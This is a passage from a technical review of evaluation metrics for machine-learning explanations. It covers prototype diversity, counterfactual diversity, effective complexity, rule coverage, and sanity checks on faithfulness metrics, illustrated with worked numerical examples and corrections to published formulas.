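The diversity formula divides by the number of examples when it should divide by the number of pairs, which grows much faster. The calculation below is an independent check that doesn't appear in the paper.

| Points | Sum of distances, each pair once | Published diversity | Mean distance per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4/3 = 1.33 | 4/3 = 1.33 |
| 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 10 | 10/5 = 2.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

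Both sets cover the same range, and the points in the larger one are closer together on average. The published score still rises by half. The corrected formula is the mean distance between two examples:

Corrected diversity = (1/(*N*(*N* − 1))) Σ *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

The published score equals the corrected one multiplied by (*N* − 1)/2. All the sets in the digit experiment had six prototypes, so the factor is 2.5 for every method and the methods' ranking doesn't change. The corrected values are 3.52, 3.84 and 4.40. But the paper also plots diversity against the number of prototypes, and that comparison is misleading because going from two prototypes to ten would multiply the published score by nine even if the average distance stayed the same.

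Other researchers have repeated the formula without the correction. *A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing* (Sofianidis, Rožanec and colleagues, 2021) prints it unchanged. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) cites it for a system that answers questions about a diabetes model. It reports an average diversity of 340.96. *MetaExplainer* (2025), a later paper on the same system, gives the same number as evidence that the samples are diverse.

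The score of 340.96 is hard to interpret. The data has eight measurements per patient, and Chari reports how widely seven of them vary. If distance is measured in a straight line between raw values, insulin accounts for about 89% of the average squared distance because its numbers vary most. Two random patients would then be roughly 160 apart, and a set of five or six would score around 340. If someone first rescaled all the measurements to vary equally, a set would need about 170 patients to score 340.

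Chari says no earlier scores existed for comparison. The digit scores did exist, but they would not have helped, because distances between images and between patients have different units. A separate problem is that the system's non-representativeness is averaged over both prototypes from ProtoDash and counterfactuals from another method, and a counterfactual should have a high loss against the original prediction. The thesis gives this average as 0.026 in a table and 0.09 in the text.

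### Outliers, irrelevant features and pixels

Outliers can inflate the score even after dividing by the number of pairs. Replacing 3 with 30 in the set {1, 2, 3} raises the mean distance from 1.33 to 19.33, although the other two points are unchanged. A corrupted image or a typing error in someone's income could therefore make a set look very broad.

The diversity formula also doesn't use the model, so differences that don't affect the model's output count in full. Suppose the applicant's three near-copies are 20, 45 and 70 years old, and the distance includes age in years. Their diversity rises from 0.20 to 33.3, while the varied applicants stay at 3.15 if they are all the same age. The bank's formula doesn't use age, so the applicant still learns almost nothing from the near-copies about why the bank refused her. Rescaling the columns would shrink this effect but not remove it.

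The pixel distance between two images may have little to do with what they show. Suppose a row of four pixels has one white pixel, in second place, and the rest are black. If the white pixel moves one place to the right, two pixels change and the distance is √2, or about 1.41. If it turns black, only one pixel changes and the distance is 1. By this measure, an image with a slightly shifted stroke is further from the original than an image with no stroke at all. In Rotated MNIST, two copies of the same 4 at different angles can therefore score as a diverse pair.

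#### Measuring distance inside the model

A neural network turns each input into a list of internal values before it makes a prediction. Measuring distance between those lists makes the diversity score depend on the model. A feature the network doesn't use, such as the age column, would no longer add distance, and two rotated copies of a 4 would be close together if the network had learned to treat them alike.

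*From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) measures prototypes this way and divides by the number of pairs. It uses straight-line distance because cosine distance compares only the directions of two lists and ignores differences in magnitude. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses cosine distance but reports it separately for prototypes of the same class and of different classes. This is useful because a set of 4s and 7s will look diverse even if all the 4s are nearly identical.

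The choice of distance can change which model scores best. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) points out that straight-line distance puts models that compare inputs by dot product at a disadvantage, and that the reverse also holds. It therefore scores each model using that model's own measure of similarity. This is fairer to each design, but it makes comparisons between models less meaningful because each model's diversity is measured by a different standard.

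Internal distance can also miss variety that an evaluator wants to show. If the network gives nearly the same internal values to thick, thin, open and closed 4s, a set containing all of them will score close to zero, even though it shows very well that the network accepts many kinds of 4. Pixel distance, despite its faults, would reflect the differences between these images. Evaluators should therefore measure distance between inputs to show how varied the accepted cases look, and internal distance to find out whether the model handles them in different ways.

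### Diversity among counterfactuals

Varied counterfactuals are useful to a rejected loan applicant because she may be unable to make some of the changes they describe. Suppose the bank tells her that it would accept her with a debt of $20,000 or $19,000. If she can't reduce her debt, neither counterfactual helps. One with her current debt but an income of $50,000 gives her another option.

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), the method of Mothilal and colleagues, builds this preference into its search. It looks for a set that minimises

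average prediction loss + *λ*₁ × average distance from the original − *λ*₂ × det(*K*)

The prediction loss pushes each example towards the desired outcome, the distance term keeps the changes small, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance. *K* is a table of similarities in which the entry for two examples is 1/(1 + their distance). Its determinant, det(*K*), is close to 1 when the examples are far apart and 0 when two are identical. For three examples whose similarities are *a*, *b* and *c*, it is 1 + 2*abc* − *a*² − *b*² − *c*².

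For numerical features, DiCE divides each difference by the feature's typical deviation from its median, then averages the results across features. If that deviation is $10,000 for both income and debt, the two debt reductions have a determinant of 0.09, and the pair with one change to debt and one to income has a determinant of 0.75.

The determinant behaves differently from the average distance in several ways, as a hand calculation on small sets shows.

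| Points | Mean distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 30 | 19.33 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Three separate points can have the same mean as two copies and one other point, but not the same determinant. The determinant also limits the effect of an outlier, because it never rises above 1. Adding points within the same range lowers it sharply, so set size is still a problem, but in the opposite direction from the published diversity formula. DiCE adds small random amounts to the table's diagonal to keep the calculation stable, so in practice duplicates score slightly above zero.

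The applicant may not be able to use a set of suggestions that has a high determinant. Mothilal and colleagues warn that a method could gain diversity by proposing very large changes, and that changing features independently can produce nonsensical advice, such as to get a higher degree and become younger. The distance term discourages large changes, but preventing nonsensical advice requires separate rules about which changes are possible.

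Researchers still use this objective. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) starts from it, and *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) uses DiCE as a baseline. The second paper writes the objective with sums in place of the two averages. With ten counterfactuals, the same *λ*₂ would give diversity a tenth of its original influence, so settings tuned for one version don't carry over to the other.

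### Coverage, prediction and redundancy

Distances between prototypes don't show whether the prototypes represent the data. A set of prototypes can score high on diversity without covering different regions of the dataset, although *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) treats a high score as a sign of such coverage.

Monke and colleagues measure coverage directly. They group the data into clusters inside the model and count a cluster as covered if some prototype is closer to its centre than the cluster's average member is. They tested MAP (Model-Agnostic Prototype) and MSP (Model-Specific Prototype) models, each with four prototypes, on ECG200, a set of normal and abnormal heart recordings. "Correctness" in the table is the share of recordings for which the model makes the same prediction as it does for the matching prototype.

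| Model | Correctness | Mean distance between prototypes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP, second run | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| MAP, fifth run | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| MSP, first run | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| MSP, fourth run | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The first MSP run had perfect correctness and the widest spacing of all ten models, but its four prototypes were all too far from the cluster centres to cover any of the clusters. Two other MSP runs also had perfect correctness and zero coverage. An evaluator who looked only at correctness and spacing would have chosen the least typical prototypes in the experiment.

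Coverage also has a weakness in that it depends on how many clusters the evaluator finds. The five MAP runs scored 0.67, 0.80, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.57, which match 4/6, 4/5, 4/6, 4/7 and 4/7. Apparently each of the four prototypes covered a different cluster in every run, and the scores varied only because the number of clusters did. With four prototypes and seven clusters, the highest possible score is about 0.57.

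*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) defines coverage using the reasons for a model's predictions. It describes each input by how much each learned concept contributed to the prediction, fits eight prototypes to eight related animal classes, and measures how well the prototypes capture those classes. Two pictures that look alike can therefore belong to different prototypes if they receive their labels for different reasons.

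Another approach is to test how well the examples predict the model's other outputs. Mothilal and colleagues use a set of counterfactuals to train a simple classifier, which gives each new case the label of its nearest example. They compare its labels with the model's on cases close to the original, and report accuracy similar to that of methods like LIME. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* does something similar with prototypes and test data. This kind of test would catch the misleading 4s if closed 4s were nearest to another digit's prototype. To test an explanation of the model, the evaluator has to compare the classifier's labels with the model's predictions, because the true labels differ from those predictions wherever the model is wrong.

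Redundancy matters most when the examples are influential training examples, the records whose removal would change a prediction most. If the bank's training data contains the same refused applicant five times, the five copies have equal influence and could fill a list of the top five, giving it a diversity of zero. The copies could also all drop off the list, like the duplicate features in the fraud model, because deleting one still leaves four in the data. To avoid repeats, a method can score each new example by what it adds to those already chosen, as ProtoDash does when it subtracts similarity to earlier prototypes.

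### When the two scores conflict

On the digits, no method was best on both scores. MMD-critic scored 9% higher than K-medoids on diversity and ProtoDash 25% higher, but their non-representativeness was 0.30 and 0.70, compared with 0.04 for K-medoids. Adding the two scores wouldn't identify the best method, because a loss and a distance have no common unit, and changing the scale of the pixels could change which method had the best total.

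Scoring many random sets of six images per digit would show how much diversity to expect without a selection method. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez report no such control for the digits. If random sets scored about 11, ProtoDash's higher loss would come with no extra diversity.

The evaluator should then look at each image's loss. If a single misclassified image causes most of the non-representativeness, it may be best to show it separately, as an example of the model's errors, and rescore the others. If the model is unsure about all six, separating one won't help, and the set is a poor guide to what the model normally treats as a 4.

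After that, the choice depends on what someone will do with the examples. The refused applicant will act on what she sees, so the bank can first exclude anyone the model would accept, then choose the most diverse set from the remaining people who are similar enough to her for a useful comparison. A developer looking for errors can accept a much higher loss, and might even search for it.

A larger set sometimes removes the conflict. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) explains that a prototype represents a small neighbourhood accurately but has to stand for a large one if the explanation is to be general. With more prototypes, each can cover a smaller neighbourhood. For the digit 4, the set could include two open 4s, two closed ones and two with thick strokes, all of which the network classifies with confidence. However, this makes the explanation longer, and the evaluator has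 to use the corrected formula to find out whether the extra examples made the set more diverse or only bigger.

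## Measuring how broadly an attribution holds

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez measure how broadly an attribution holds by looking at the features it ranks lowest. If those features can take any value without changing the prediction, the explanation also holds for other inputs that share the top-ranked features. Diversity, which measures how broadly a set of examples applies, can't be used here because an attribution has no examples to compare.

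Effective complexity is the smallest number of top-ranked features that must stay fixed for the prediction to stay nearly unchanged. In symbols, it is the smallest *k* for which

E[*ℓ*(*y*\*, *f*(top *k* features fixed, the others random))] < *ε*

The tolerance *ε* sets how much average loss still counts as "nearly unchanged". An evaluator fixes the top feature, draws random values for all the others many times, and averages the loss. If the average is above *ε*, the evaluator also fixes the second feature, and continues down the ranking until the average is within *ε*. According to Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, a low score means that the explanation is both simple and broad. In return, they accept some loss of accuracy, since the explanation leaves out features with small effects.

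The printed definition mistakenly includes *k* + 1 features in its "top *k*" set, so code that follows it literally would report 2 where the paper reports 3.

### Three features or four

On the six-input test function, the paper reports an effective complexity of 3 for saliency and input times gradient, 4 for integrated gradients and 6 for random attributions. The paper doesn't state the tolerance. The errors below come from an independent hand calculation, which again assumes squared error and replacement values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two ignored inputs vary freely in every row.

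| Fixed | Free | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₃ | *x*₂ | 0.002 |
| *x*₀, *x*₁ | *x*₂, *x*₃ | 0.106 |
| *x*₁, *x*₃ | *x*₀, *x*₂ | 0.526 |
| *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | *x*₀ | 0.513 |

Saliency and input times gradient both rank *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₃ as the top three inputs. Integrated gradients ranks *x*₀ fourth, and leaving *x*₀ free causes a large error, so its top four inputs must all be held fixed. Any tolerance between 0.002 and 0.106 therefore gives the published scores.

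The scores change with the tolerance. At 0.001, all three methods score 4. At 0.2, saliency scores 2, input times gradient 3 and integrated gradients 4. But a squared error of 0.2 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.45 in an output of 1.40, and few people would call that output nearly unchanged.

With so few features, a random ordering can also score well by chance. At a tolerance of 0.05, half of all random orderings would score 6, but one in five would score 4 or lower, which is at least as good as integrated gradients.

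### Six words out of 25

For the news excerpt about the alleged coup plot, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez added a second test. They kept each method's top words, replaced the others with random words from the news collection, and counted how often the network still chose the same topic.

| Method | Words kept, out of 25 | Share of altered texts with the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 17 | 0.77 |
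| Input times gradient | 13 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 0.76 |

They conclude that integrated gradients gave the broadest explanation, because it did about as well as the other methods with far fewer words. But the similar shares are weak confirmation. Effective complexity had already set the number of words for each method so that the average loss fell just below the tolerance, which should make the methods do about equally well. Keeping six words for every method would have been a better test. The experiment also needed a control with six random words, in case the network assigns this topic to almost any jumble of words.

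In the paper's sample texts, integrated gradients kept six words, including "coup", "equatorial" and "guinea". The 17 words that saliency kept include none of these, but do include "mercenaries", "guilty" and "plotting". These two very different groups of words preserve the topic about equally often, so the small group that integrated gradients found may not be the only one that works.

#### The right group in the wrong order

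Integrated gradients scored only 0.20 for monotonicity on the same excerpt. This is compatible with its effective complexity score, which depends on whether the top six words are enough, regardless of the order of the other 19. Monotonicity hides the words one at a time and compares the order of all 25.

The fraud model from earlier shows how much the scores can differ. It adds 1 point if the card is abroad or the device is new, and 0.3 points at night. Suppose all three conditions hold for this payment, and each holds for half of all payments, independently of the others. The same attribution as before (0.5 for location, 0.5 for device and 0.3 for night) has a monotonicity of −1, the worst possible score.

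Its effective complexity at a tolerance of 0.05 is 1, the best possible. Fixing the location keeps the full point whatever the device is. Leaving the time free lowers the score by 0.3 points half the time, so the expected squared error is 0.045, below the tolerance. The order that monotonicity prefers, with night first, needs two features, because fixing only the time loses the full point in a quarter of cases and gives an error of 0.25.

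### Scanned documents

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, adapt effective complexity to models that process scanned documents. It is one of 17 metrics that they apply to 13 attribution methods, using four models and eight datasets. Their version works like this:

1. Group the features into whole words and patches of the image.
2. Replace the least important 1% of groups with fixed baselines, such as a mask marker in place of a word.
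3. Square the change in the output and divide it by the square of the original output.
4. Replace another 1% and repeat until the result exceeds 0.1.
5. Report the share of groups still in place.

The threshold is generous because the probability of the predicted class can fall from 0.95 to 0.65 and still pass. The fixed baselines also weaken the claim about broadness. A prediction may hold when a word is masked but not when it is replaced with another word, so this version doesn't show that the unimportant words can vary freely.

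Stopping at the first failure can also change the score. Suppose replacing one group raises the output by 40% and replacing the next lowers it by the same amount. The search stops at the first group, even though replacing both would leave the output unchanged. The original definition is based on the smallest set that works, so both groups could be removed under it.

Saifullah and colleagues compared how four complexity metrics rank the attribution methods. Three describe only the attribution's shape, and these agreed moderately, with correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66. The fourth, effective complexity, correlated very weakly with two of these and not at all with the other. The researchers expected this, because effective complexity is the only metric of the four that runs the model on altered inputs.

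One of the other three is entropy, which Bhatt and colleagues proposed as a measure of complexity. It is low when a few features hold most of the total attribution. Saliency's entropy on the test function is 1.17. Giving its two largest values to the ignored inputs and zero to *x*₀ and *x*₁ would leave the entropy unchanged but raise the effective complexity from 3 to 6 at a tolerance of 0.05. An explanation can therefore look concise while highlighting the wrong features. Saifullah and colleagues average all four metrics into one complexity ranking, which hides the difference between entropy and effective complexity.

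Effective complexity is also slow to compute, because each prediction has its own order of removal. For a model that labels every word on a form, tests of this kind took about 2.3 seconds per label. Forms in one of the datasets have 179 labels on average, so scoring one attribution method on one form would take nearly seven minutes.

### Rules that state where they apply

Effective complexity fixes features at their exact values. In the test function, "*x*₀ = 0.24, *x*₁ = 0.48 and *x*₃ = 0.99" matches almost no other input, so an explanation can have low effective complexity and still not apply broadly. A rule can use ranges instead of exact values.

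*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with an if-then rule and measures the rule's precision and coverage. Precision is the probability that the model makes the same prediction on inputs that satisfy the rule. Coverage is the probability that an input satisfies the rule. The method looks for the rule with the most coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. For a model of loan risk, one rule was that a credit score of 649 or below means a bad loan.

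The bank's formula and its cut-off score of 5 show the difference. Suppose incomes are spread evenly up to $80,000 and debts up to $60,000, independently. For the applicant with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $30,000, fixing either feature alone leaves more than a 40% chance that the decision changes. Her effective complexity is therefore 2 out of 2, which suggests the explanation isn't broad at all. But the rule "income of at most $40,000 and debt of at least $30,000" always leads to a refusal, and it covers a quarter of all applicants.

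Precision and coverage measure different things, although *MAnchors* (2025) describes them together as a measure of faithfulness. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) shows that precision is the same as its measure of sufficiency. Coverage is closer to broadness. In *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021), a rule with one condition on health records has a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22, so it is reliable where it applies but does not apply to 78% of the cases.

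Ribeiro and colleagues think attributions mislead people about how broadly they hold. A LIME explanation of "This movie is not bad" may give "not" a positive weight, and a reader may wrongly expect "not" to help in other sentences. A rule that requires both "not" and "bad" makes clear when it applies.

For text, coverage and effective complexity are closely related. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) explains that, because of how Anchors samples texts, the rule with the most coverage is also the shortest. If each word remained in half of the altered texts, independently of the others, a rule of six words would cover 1.6% of them and a rule of 17 words less than 0.001%. These percentages are shares of altered copies of one text, so a rule with high coverage may still apply to few real articles.

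### Coarser features

An attribution can also use ranges if someone converts the features before explaining the prediction. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez evaluate this conversion separately, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They compute it between the original and converted features, where a low value suggests a simpler and broader explanation. They also compute it between the converted features and the model's prediction, where a high value suggests the explanation can still be faithful.

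For example, suppose there are eight equally common income levels and a model refuses everyone in the lowest four. The exact level carries 3 bits of information, but determining the decision takes only 1. Splitting the levels into a lower and an upper half keeps that 1 bit. Splitting them into odd and even levels also keeps 1 bit, but that bit reveals nothing about the decision.

The Avila experiment with LIME and the decision tree compared three versions of the features. The third version replaced each measurement with a range that a small tree had chosen for that measurement.

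| Features given to LIME | Information shared with the original features | Information shared with the prediction | LIME's local fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.80 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Three overwritten with −10 | 3.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Ranges | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Overwriting the features gave the best fit but produced the misleading explanation described earlier. Both of the tree's rules for the copyist it had chosen require a distance between columns above −0.10, so a value of −10 rules that copyist out. Using ranges gave the worst fit, but LIME's explanation agreed with the tree's rules better than it did when the features were overwritten.

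Mutual information would not have exposed the misleading explanation either. The overwritten features share slightly more information with the prediction than the originals do (0.51 versus 0.49). Overwriting a column can't add information, so the difference must be estimation error. The metric also averages over the whole dataset, and overwriting a column may matter little on average but still make the explanation of one sample misleading, as it did here. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez warn that lower mutual information need not mean a less accurate explanation.

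### Credit for the explanation or the model

A network that assigns every text the same topic has an effective complexity of 1 under any attribution, even a random one. The score therefore depends partly on the model, and a low score doesn't always mean the model is good.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for small sets of pixels that still produce a confident prediction when all other pixels are replaced with the dataset's average value. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough on average for 99% confidence. These pixels looked meaningless to people. The sets also differed between models. One network was 94.8% accurate when given only its own 5% of pixels, but a second network with the same design was only 25.8% accurate on those same pixels.

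Heavily masked images are unlike the training data, so these results could be an artifact of masking. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new classifiers on only the selected pixels, and the new classifiers lost little accuracy on test images. This suggests that the pixels carry real patterns in the dataset, although their positions might also reveal the class, as a bird-shaped hole can in ROAR. They also found that incorrect predictions often depended on smaller sets of pixels, so a low effective complexity would be a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

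Comparing attribution methods on the same model and input avoids part of this problem, since only the ranking differs. The evaluator can then subtract the size of the smallest set any ranking could find from the size of each method's set. On the test function at a tolerance of 0.05, the smallest set has three features, because fixing any two leaves an error of at least 0.106. Saliency and input-times-gradient both reach this minimum, and integrated gradients needs four features.

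Nobody has published the size of the smallest group of words that is enough for the news excerpt. There are 53,130 ways to choose five of its 25 words, so testing each with 100 random fillings would take about 5.3 million runs of a small network. If any group of five were enough, integrated gradients would not have found the smallest group.

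## Checking whether the metric can be trusted

A poor faithfulness score can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the metric is. To separate the two, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) uses the concepts of reliability and validity from psychological testing. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Validity requires reliability, but a reliable metric can still be wrong in the same way every time. An evaluator can check for both by scoring random attributions, testing the metric on cases with known answers, repeating the scoring, and comparing the results with those of other metrics.

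### Scoring random attributions

The easiest check is to give every feature a random number, score the result, and count how often a real attribution scores better. If the two score about equally well, the metric doesn't distinguish an explanation from noise.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, turned this into a measurement called diagnosticity:

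D = P(the metric prefers *u* to *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v*)

Nobody knows which of two real attributions is more faithful, so each test pair had one real attribution (*u*) and one random one (*v*). The test used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text collections and two classifiers, the language model BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN).

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per text |
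|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Monotonicity, computed as a correlation | 73% | 75% | 87 |
| Single-feature correlation | 67% | 71% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 68% | 64% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8% | 10% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are both accurate and need little computation. But even comprehensiveness failed to score the real attribution higher about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

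The 8% in the last row is far below the 50% of a coin toss because Chan and colleagues count ties as failures. That metric gives only 1 or 0, and removing a single word seldom changes the label, so both attributions usually score 0. If the label changed for 14% of real attributions and 5% of random ones, independently, the real one would score higher 13% of the time and the random one 4%. Such a metric favours the real attribution more often than the random one, but most comparisons are ties.

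The same check can give a very different result for a metric with nearly the same name. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of only 0.39 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.35 for normalised sufficiency. The paper's "soft" versions scored 0.53 and 0.46. They randomly mask parts of each word's vector (the list of numbers that represents it in the model) instead of removing or keeping whole words, and the word's attribution determines how much they mask. Ties may account for part of the gap, but an evaluator can't assume that a diagnosticity figure from one paper holds for another version of the metric on other data.

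Diagnosticity also depends on the assumption that a real attribution is always more faithful than a random one. Chan and colleagues prove that if this is false for some share of the pairs, the estimate is off by at most that share. If it is false for one pair in fifty, each score could be off by two points, enough to erase the gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

The random numbers also need to be the right size. Chan and colleagues drew them from between 0 and 1, while Sithakoul and colleagues drew them from the range of the real attributions. Under a metric such as infidelity, which penalises errors in size, numbers on the wrong scale would score worse than the real attribution whatever their order. Shuffling the real attribution's values among the features avoids this problem entirely.

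#### When real attributions lose

Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and scored four attribution methods on all 10,000 test images. One of their tests starts by removing the pixels a method ranks least important, so the output should hardly fall. Two of the methods, input times gradient and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), scored worse on this test than the average of 100 random pixel orders.

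Both methods give negative attributions to pixels that count against the predicted class. The test removes those pixels first, which should raise the class's probability. But on 59% of the images the network was already more than 99% confident, so the probability could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat the random orders. So the failure came at least partly from the test's use of probabilities, though an evaluator who saw only the average would have blamed the attributions.

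### Testing on known answers

Beating random numbers is an easy test for a metric. A harder test uses a model whose reasons the evaluator already knows. The evaluator writes down a correct attribution and some wrong ones, then checks whether the metric ranks the correct one first.

In the earlier fraud model, for example, the card's location and the new device duplicate each other, and the single-feature correlation gave a reasonable attribution the worst possible score, −1. A bad attribution of 0 for location, 0 for device and 0.3 for night leaves out the main reason for the model's output but scores 1, so this metric fails. If the evaluator hides the features in pairs instead, the two scores swap and the metric passes.

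*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies diagnosticity to language models' explanations written in ordinary sentences, and edits the model to control which explanation is faithful. In its example, a model correctly answers that the singer Rihanna is not a researcher because it has stored her occupation as singer. An explanation that cites her album sales or gives the wrong occupation is unfaithful, so a good metric should score it lower than a faithful one.

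Known answers are easiest to get for simple models, which limits what they show about more complex ones. Tomsett and colleagues first tried to create true attribution maps by generating images from rules. This worked only with very simple models, and the results didn't match what they later found with more complex models and datasets.

#### What high accuracy doesn't prove

Researchers often plant a signal in synthetic data and train an ordinary model on it. Even if the model is accurate, it may not use the planted features, so treating them as the right answer can be a mistake. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) explains why.

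One of their examples is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model has to know a patient's age to judge the reading. With invented numbers, and equally many patients of each kind:

| Patient | Normal rise due to age | Blood pressure reading above the young healthy level |
|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 0 | 0 |
| Young, ill | 0 | 20 |
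| Old, healthy | 20 | 20 |
| Old, ill | 20 | 40 |

A model given only the reading can't distinguish the second patient from the third, so its accuracy is at most 75%. A model that subtracts the age rise from the reading is right every time. Age alone doesn't help predict who is ill, since half of each age group is ill. Age is what statisticians call a suppressor variable, a feature that improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

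Accuracy of 100% proves that the model doesn't use only the reading. Someone who planted the disease in the reading might draw the opposite conclusion from that accuracy, and then give a metric a low mark for favouring an attribution that includes age, even though the metric was right about the model.

The irrelevant feature can even get the larger weight. In a noisier example by Haufe and colleagues, the best linear model gives the irrelevant feature −*c* × *s*₁/*s*₂ times the weight of the informative one. *c* is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the spread of the noise in the informative and irrelevant features, respectively. With a correlation of 0.8, the irrelevant feature's weight is 80% as large as the informative feature's if the spreads are equal, and 160% as large if *s*₁ is twice *s*₂.

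Duplicate columns cause a similar problem. If two columns both contain the planted signal, as with the applicant's income and her payslip total, accuracy doesn't show which one the model uses. An evaluator can find out by shuffling one column at a time in the test data and checking whether the model's output changes. Shuffling age in the blood-pressure example lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, so the model uses age. Writing the model's formula by hand is safer, though it brings back the limits of simple models.

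### Repeating the score

An attribution method that wins on average may not be the best one for the next input. Tomsett and colleagues tested this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement among judges. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods by their scores:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for the test that replaces pixels with the dataset's average colour, starting with the most important. At that value, rankings from different images still differed about half as much as chance would predict.

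Even 0.48 overstates how consistently the metric ranks attribution methods across images, because the ranking included an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the model. The edge detector's rank varied less from image to image than the ranks of the real attribution methods, which raised alpha. Without the edge detector, alpha fell to 0.37, and filling the pixels with random colours instead of the average lowered it to 0.13. For the single-feature correlation, alpha was 0.04 with the average colour and 0.09 with random colours.

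A low alpha doesn't prove the metric is at fault, because one attribution method might be more faithful on pictures of frogs and another on pictures of ships. A perfect metric would then also rank them differently from image to image. To isolate the metric's own noise, the evaluator should score the same attribution of the same image again with new random replacement colours. Tomsett and colleagues left out repeat testing because their methods and model always give the same result, but the random colours change between runs.

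The metric's settings also affect which explanation method ranks first. On the most-important-first test, input times gradient came first when pixels were replaced with the average colour, but SHAP came first when they were replaced with random colours. Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one dataset, and they present their results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They advise people to rerun the checks on their own model and data.

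#### Tabular data in 2026

Most of these metrics were first used on images. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (May 2026), Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues tested five of them on 32 tabular datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features. They trained three kinds of model on each dataset: logistic regression and two that combine many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that samples random combinations of features) and feature ablation, which replaces each feature with its average and records the change in output.

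They grouped the models by F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, into ten bands from 50% to 100%. The table gives the lowest and highest band averages for cases that all three models classified correctly. Selectivity is another name for the deletion test, and average sensitivity measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

| Attribution method | Single-feature correlation (high is better) | Selectivity (low is better) | Average sensitivity (low is better) |
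|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Some of the instability may be sampling noise. Kernel SHAP drew only 200 random combinations per explanation, so it could explain the same input differently from one run to the next. Running it twice on the same record would show how much of the 0.99 to 1.40 comes from this noise.

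The tables also contain an impossible result. In the band with the best models, LIME's average sensitivity is 0.374 but its maximum sensitivity is 0.344, and a maximum can't be lower than the average of the same numbers. The two metrics must have been computed with different random changes or different calculations, although the paper describes them as based on the same process. When one quantity can't be lower than another, checking their order is easy and can catch this kind of error.

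Results from different datasets aren't always comparable either. Pereira and colleagues found that complexity, measured by entropy, had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of features. Part of this correlation comes from the formula, because entropy can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of features, which is 1.39 for 4 features and 7.48 for 1,776.

### Comparing metrics with each other

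If two metrics measure the same thing, they should rank the same explanations highly. Chan and colleagues give an example in which they don't. For the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", sufficiency ranked single-word removal first of four attribution methods and LIME last. A second metric, which counts how many words must be removed before the label changes, ranked LIME first and single-word removal last. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.8.

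To check whether metrics agree over whole datasets, Tomsett and colleagues correlated the scores that two metrics gave to the same images, separately for each attribution method. Scores from the single-feature correlation and the most-important-first test had correlations of 0.00 to 0.34 across the four methods. Even when both sets of scores came from the same test with different fillings, the correlations were only 0.58 to 0.77.

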